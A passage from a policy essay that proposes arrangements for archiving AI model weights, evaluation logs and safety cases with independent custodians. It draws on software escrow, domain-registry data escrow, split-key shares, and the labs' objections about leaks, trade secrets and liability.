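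Government AI institutes understand the material better than other public bodies do, and they already hold records of their own tests. But they are very young. The British and American institutes both started after 2022, and both changed their names and emphasis in 2025. A government might also want to use the weights itself, so a lab would need a legal limit on what the institute could do with them.

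Escrow agents are paid to keep other companies' source code secret. They can change owners, as when Iron Mountain sold its escrow business to NCC Group in 2021. The new owner normally has to honour existing contracts, but it can raise prices or decline to renew.

Universities last a long time and have researchers who would use the material. Archives have long accepted papers under conditions set by donors (Authors Alliance, *Library and Archives 101*, 2026), but courts can override those conditions. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them sealed until the speakers died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed the interviews on behalf of British authorities, and the college eventually had to hand some over.

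Rival labs already have the strongest security and could run each other's models, but they also have the most to gain from examining them. If five rivals each held one share in a 3-of-5 split, any three could rebuild a competitor's model. A slump in the AI industry could bankrupt several of them at once, and competition law might restrict agreements between them.

A custodian in any of these groups could refuse a deletion request from the lab, its creditors or its new owner, but would have to obey a valid court order. National archives and universities in different countries are the best choices for long-term custody, provided they hold only shares. Government institutes and escrow agents are better suited to recent material that needs frequent deliveries and checks.

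### How software escrow works

A business that depends on a supplier's program can usually run it but can't repair it without the source code, the version that programmers read and edit. If the supplier closes, the customer is stuck. Software escrow gives a neutral agent a copy to release in that case:

1. The supplier, the customer and the agent sign a contract that lists the files and the conditions for releasing them.
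2. The supplier delivers the source code with instructions for building the program, and sends updates after new releases.
3. The agent verifies the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a thorough one, engineers build the program from the deposit and compare it with the version the customer uses.
4. If the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the program, the customer asks for release. The agent informs the supplier, who usually has a short period to object. An arbitrator or court settles any dispute.
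5. After release, the customer may use the code for a limited purpose, usually to maintain its own system.

For a model, the deposit should be the full inference bundle, and the thorough check should be the restore test. The agent could watch the test at the lab, record the hashes and seal the files there, so that the model doesn't have to run at a second site.

Insolvency is the main reason for escrow, but it can also interfere with the release of the deposited material. American bankruptcy law generally doesn't enforce clauses that end or change a contract merely because one side has filed for bankruptcy. Lawyers therefore add release conditions based on the supplier's conduct, such as failing to maintain the program for 30 days. They also describe the escrow contract as supplementary to the customer's licence, because section 365(n) protects a licence holder's rights under such contracts.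 Some contracts let the supplier keep the copyright but transfer ownership of the physical drive or tape to the escrow agent, which makes it harder for a bankruptcy trustee to demand it back.

An archive needs several changes to the usual contract. Escrow agents commonly return or destroy the deposit when the contract ends or nobody pays the fee, so the lab would have to pay in advance and give up its right to recall the files. Somebody must also be able to request release on behalf of people who have no licence, including researchers not yet born. A public body could do this. The contract should separate release from publication, because different events justify different kinds of access:

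| Event | Who receives the model | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| The lab loses its own copies | The lab | Restore its archive |
| The lab closes and no successor accepts the duty to preserve | A new custodian | Store it under the same terms |
| A court or official investigator needs a test | Approved experts | Run stated tests in a secure building |
| A review date arrives | Nobody automatically | Reviewers choose between continued secrecy, supervised research and publication |

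NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a US government report on open weights, describes two ways of restricting weights that would otherwise be public. Structured access sets rules for who may perform which tasks with a model, such as running it or training it further. Staged release gives progressively more people access over time. Both could guide the reviewers, who could use the same stages to open an archive gradually.

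### Separate arrangements for weights, logs and safety cases

A single contract for everything would either expose the weights too much or restrict access to the safety cases unnecessarily. The following arrangement is a sketch that no lab has adopted.

| Material | Form of deposit | Delivery | Custodians | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference bundle | Encrypted pieces with a split key, or Shamir shares for dangerous models | Once, at or soon after release | Five, in at least three countries | Only after one of the events above |
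| Evaluation and incident logs | Encrypted pieces with a split key | Daily | Escrow agents and government institutes at first, national archives later | Investigators, then researchers after a review |
| Logs of users' conversations | Hashes and statistics, with contents only for incidents | Daily | Witnesses, plus the custodians of incident logs | Contents only for investigators |
| Published safety cases | Full copies | At every revision | As many libraries as possible | Everyone |
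| Unredacted safety cases | Encrypted copies with a split key | At every revision | National archives in different countries | Regulators and courts, then everyone after about ten years unless a passage remains dangerous |

No country should have more than two of the five custodians of the weights. In a 3-of-5 split, any three shares can rebuild the model, so a government that could give orders to only two custodians could neither rebuild it from their shares nor make it unrecoverable by having those shares destroyed. The lab might need an export licence to send even an unreadable share abroad.

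Daily delivery of logs has a precedent in the domain name system. Companies that run newer internet domains such as .shop must send their registration data to an independent escrow agent every day. The agent checks each delivery and reports to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, which can obtain the data if the company fails. An AI archive would need a public body in ICANN's role. The amount of data is also manageable. If a lab produced 19 TB of test transcripts a year, it could send them over a steady connection of about five megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses.

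A thousand safety cases of five megabytes each would fit on a cheap memory stick, so labs could deposit them now, before anyone agrees on how to handle weights.

### The labs' objections

Labs have good reason to distrust outside custodians. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. The weights in the leaked file had been rounded, so it did not preserve the original.

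In both cases outsiders had files they could run, whereas a custodian with one share could not leak a working model. A lab could also delay the deposit until thieves have less interest in the model and testers have had time to discover hidden abilities, which Haggstrom considers the main danger. But the lab would be the only holder during the delay. If one institution has a 1% yearly risk of losing the model, as assumed earlier, waiting five years means a 4.9% chance of losing it before anyone else receives a share. The lab could avoid this by depositing shares at release and setting a later date for any access.

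Trade secrets are a stronger objection to making an archive public than to depositing models in it. vale.rocks notes that a retired model may still contain techniques its successors use. But *Proof of retention*, the 2026 proposal for regular public proofs of storage, stresses that preserving a model doesn't mean releasing it. American law protects a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a deposit under a confidentiality agreement can meet that test. Drug regulation offers a precedent. Manufacturers give the US Food and Drug Administration confidential production details in "drug master files", which the agency can consult when it reviews another company's product without showing them to that company.

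*Position* (2025) proposes a substitute that reveals less. Labs would have to release "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their frontier models but much smaller, after a set delay. The paper collects evidence that findings often transfer between models of different sizes. Outsiders could study an analog freely, but it couldn't settle whether the original model had a particular dangerous ability, since some abilities appear only in larger models. Analogs would therefore be useful alongside an archive of the original weights, but not as a replacement for it.

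Liability is harder to resolve. If thieves used an archived model to hurt people, victims might sue the lab and the custodian. Copyright owners might also argue that weights which can reproduce their books are unauthorised copies. Johnson and Obradovich proposed that developers face no penalties for keeping outdated models available, but vale.rocks doubts that lawmakers would agree. Storing unreadable shares carries much less risk than running a public service, and a contract can require the lab to pay the custodian's legal costs. But a bankrupt lab could not pay, so the custodian would also need insurance.

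Depositing documents also carries legal risks. A company that gives an outsider its lawyers' advice can lose the right to keep that advice out of court. Before depositing a safety case, the lab can remove such advice and note the removal. It shouldn't remove the engineers' objections, which later readers would need most.

A lab that won't let anyone else hold its weights could still deposit its documents and evaluation records elsewhere. Outsiders can collect the public documents without the lab's permission. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* followed 141 sets of terms from 48 AI services, checking for changes twice a day. A law clinic at the French university Sciences Po started the collection in September 2023, and volunteers took it over when the research project ended. Its listed tracking period ends on December 1, 2025. Even a collection of small public text files needs a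 custodian with lasting staff and funding.
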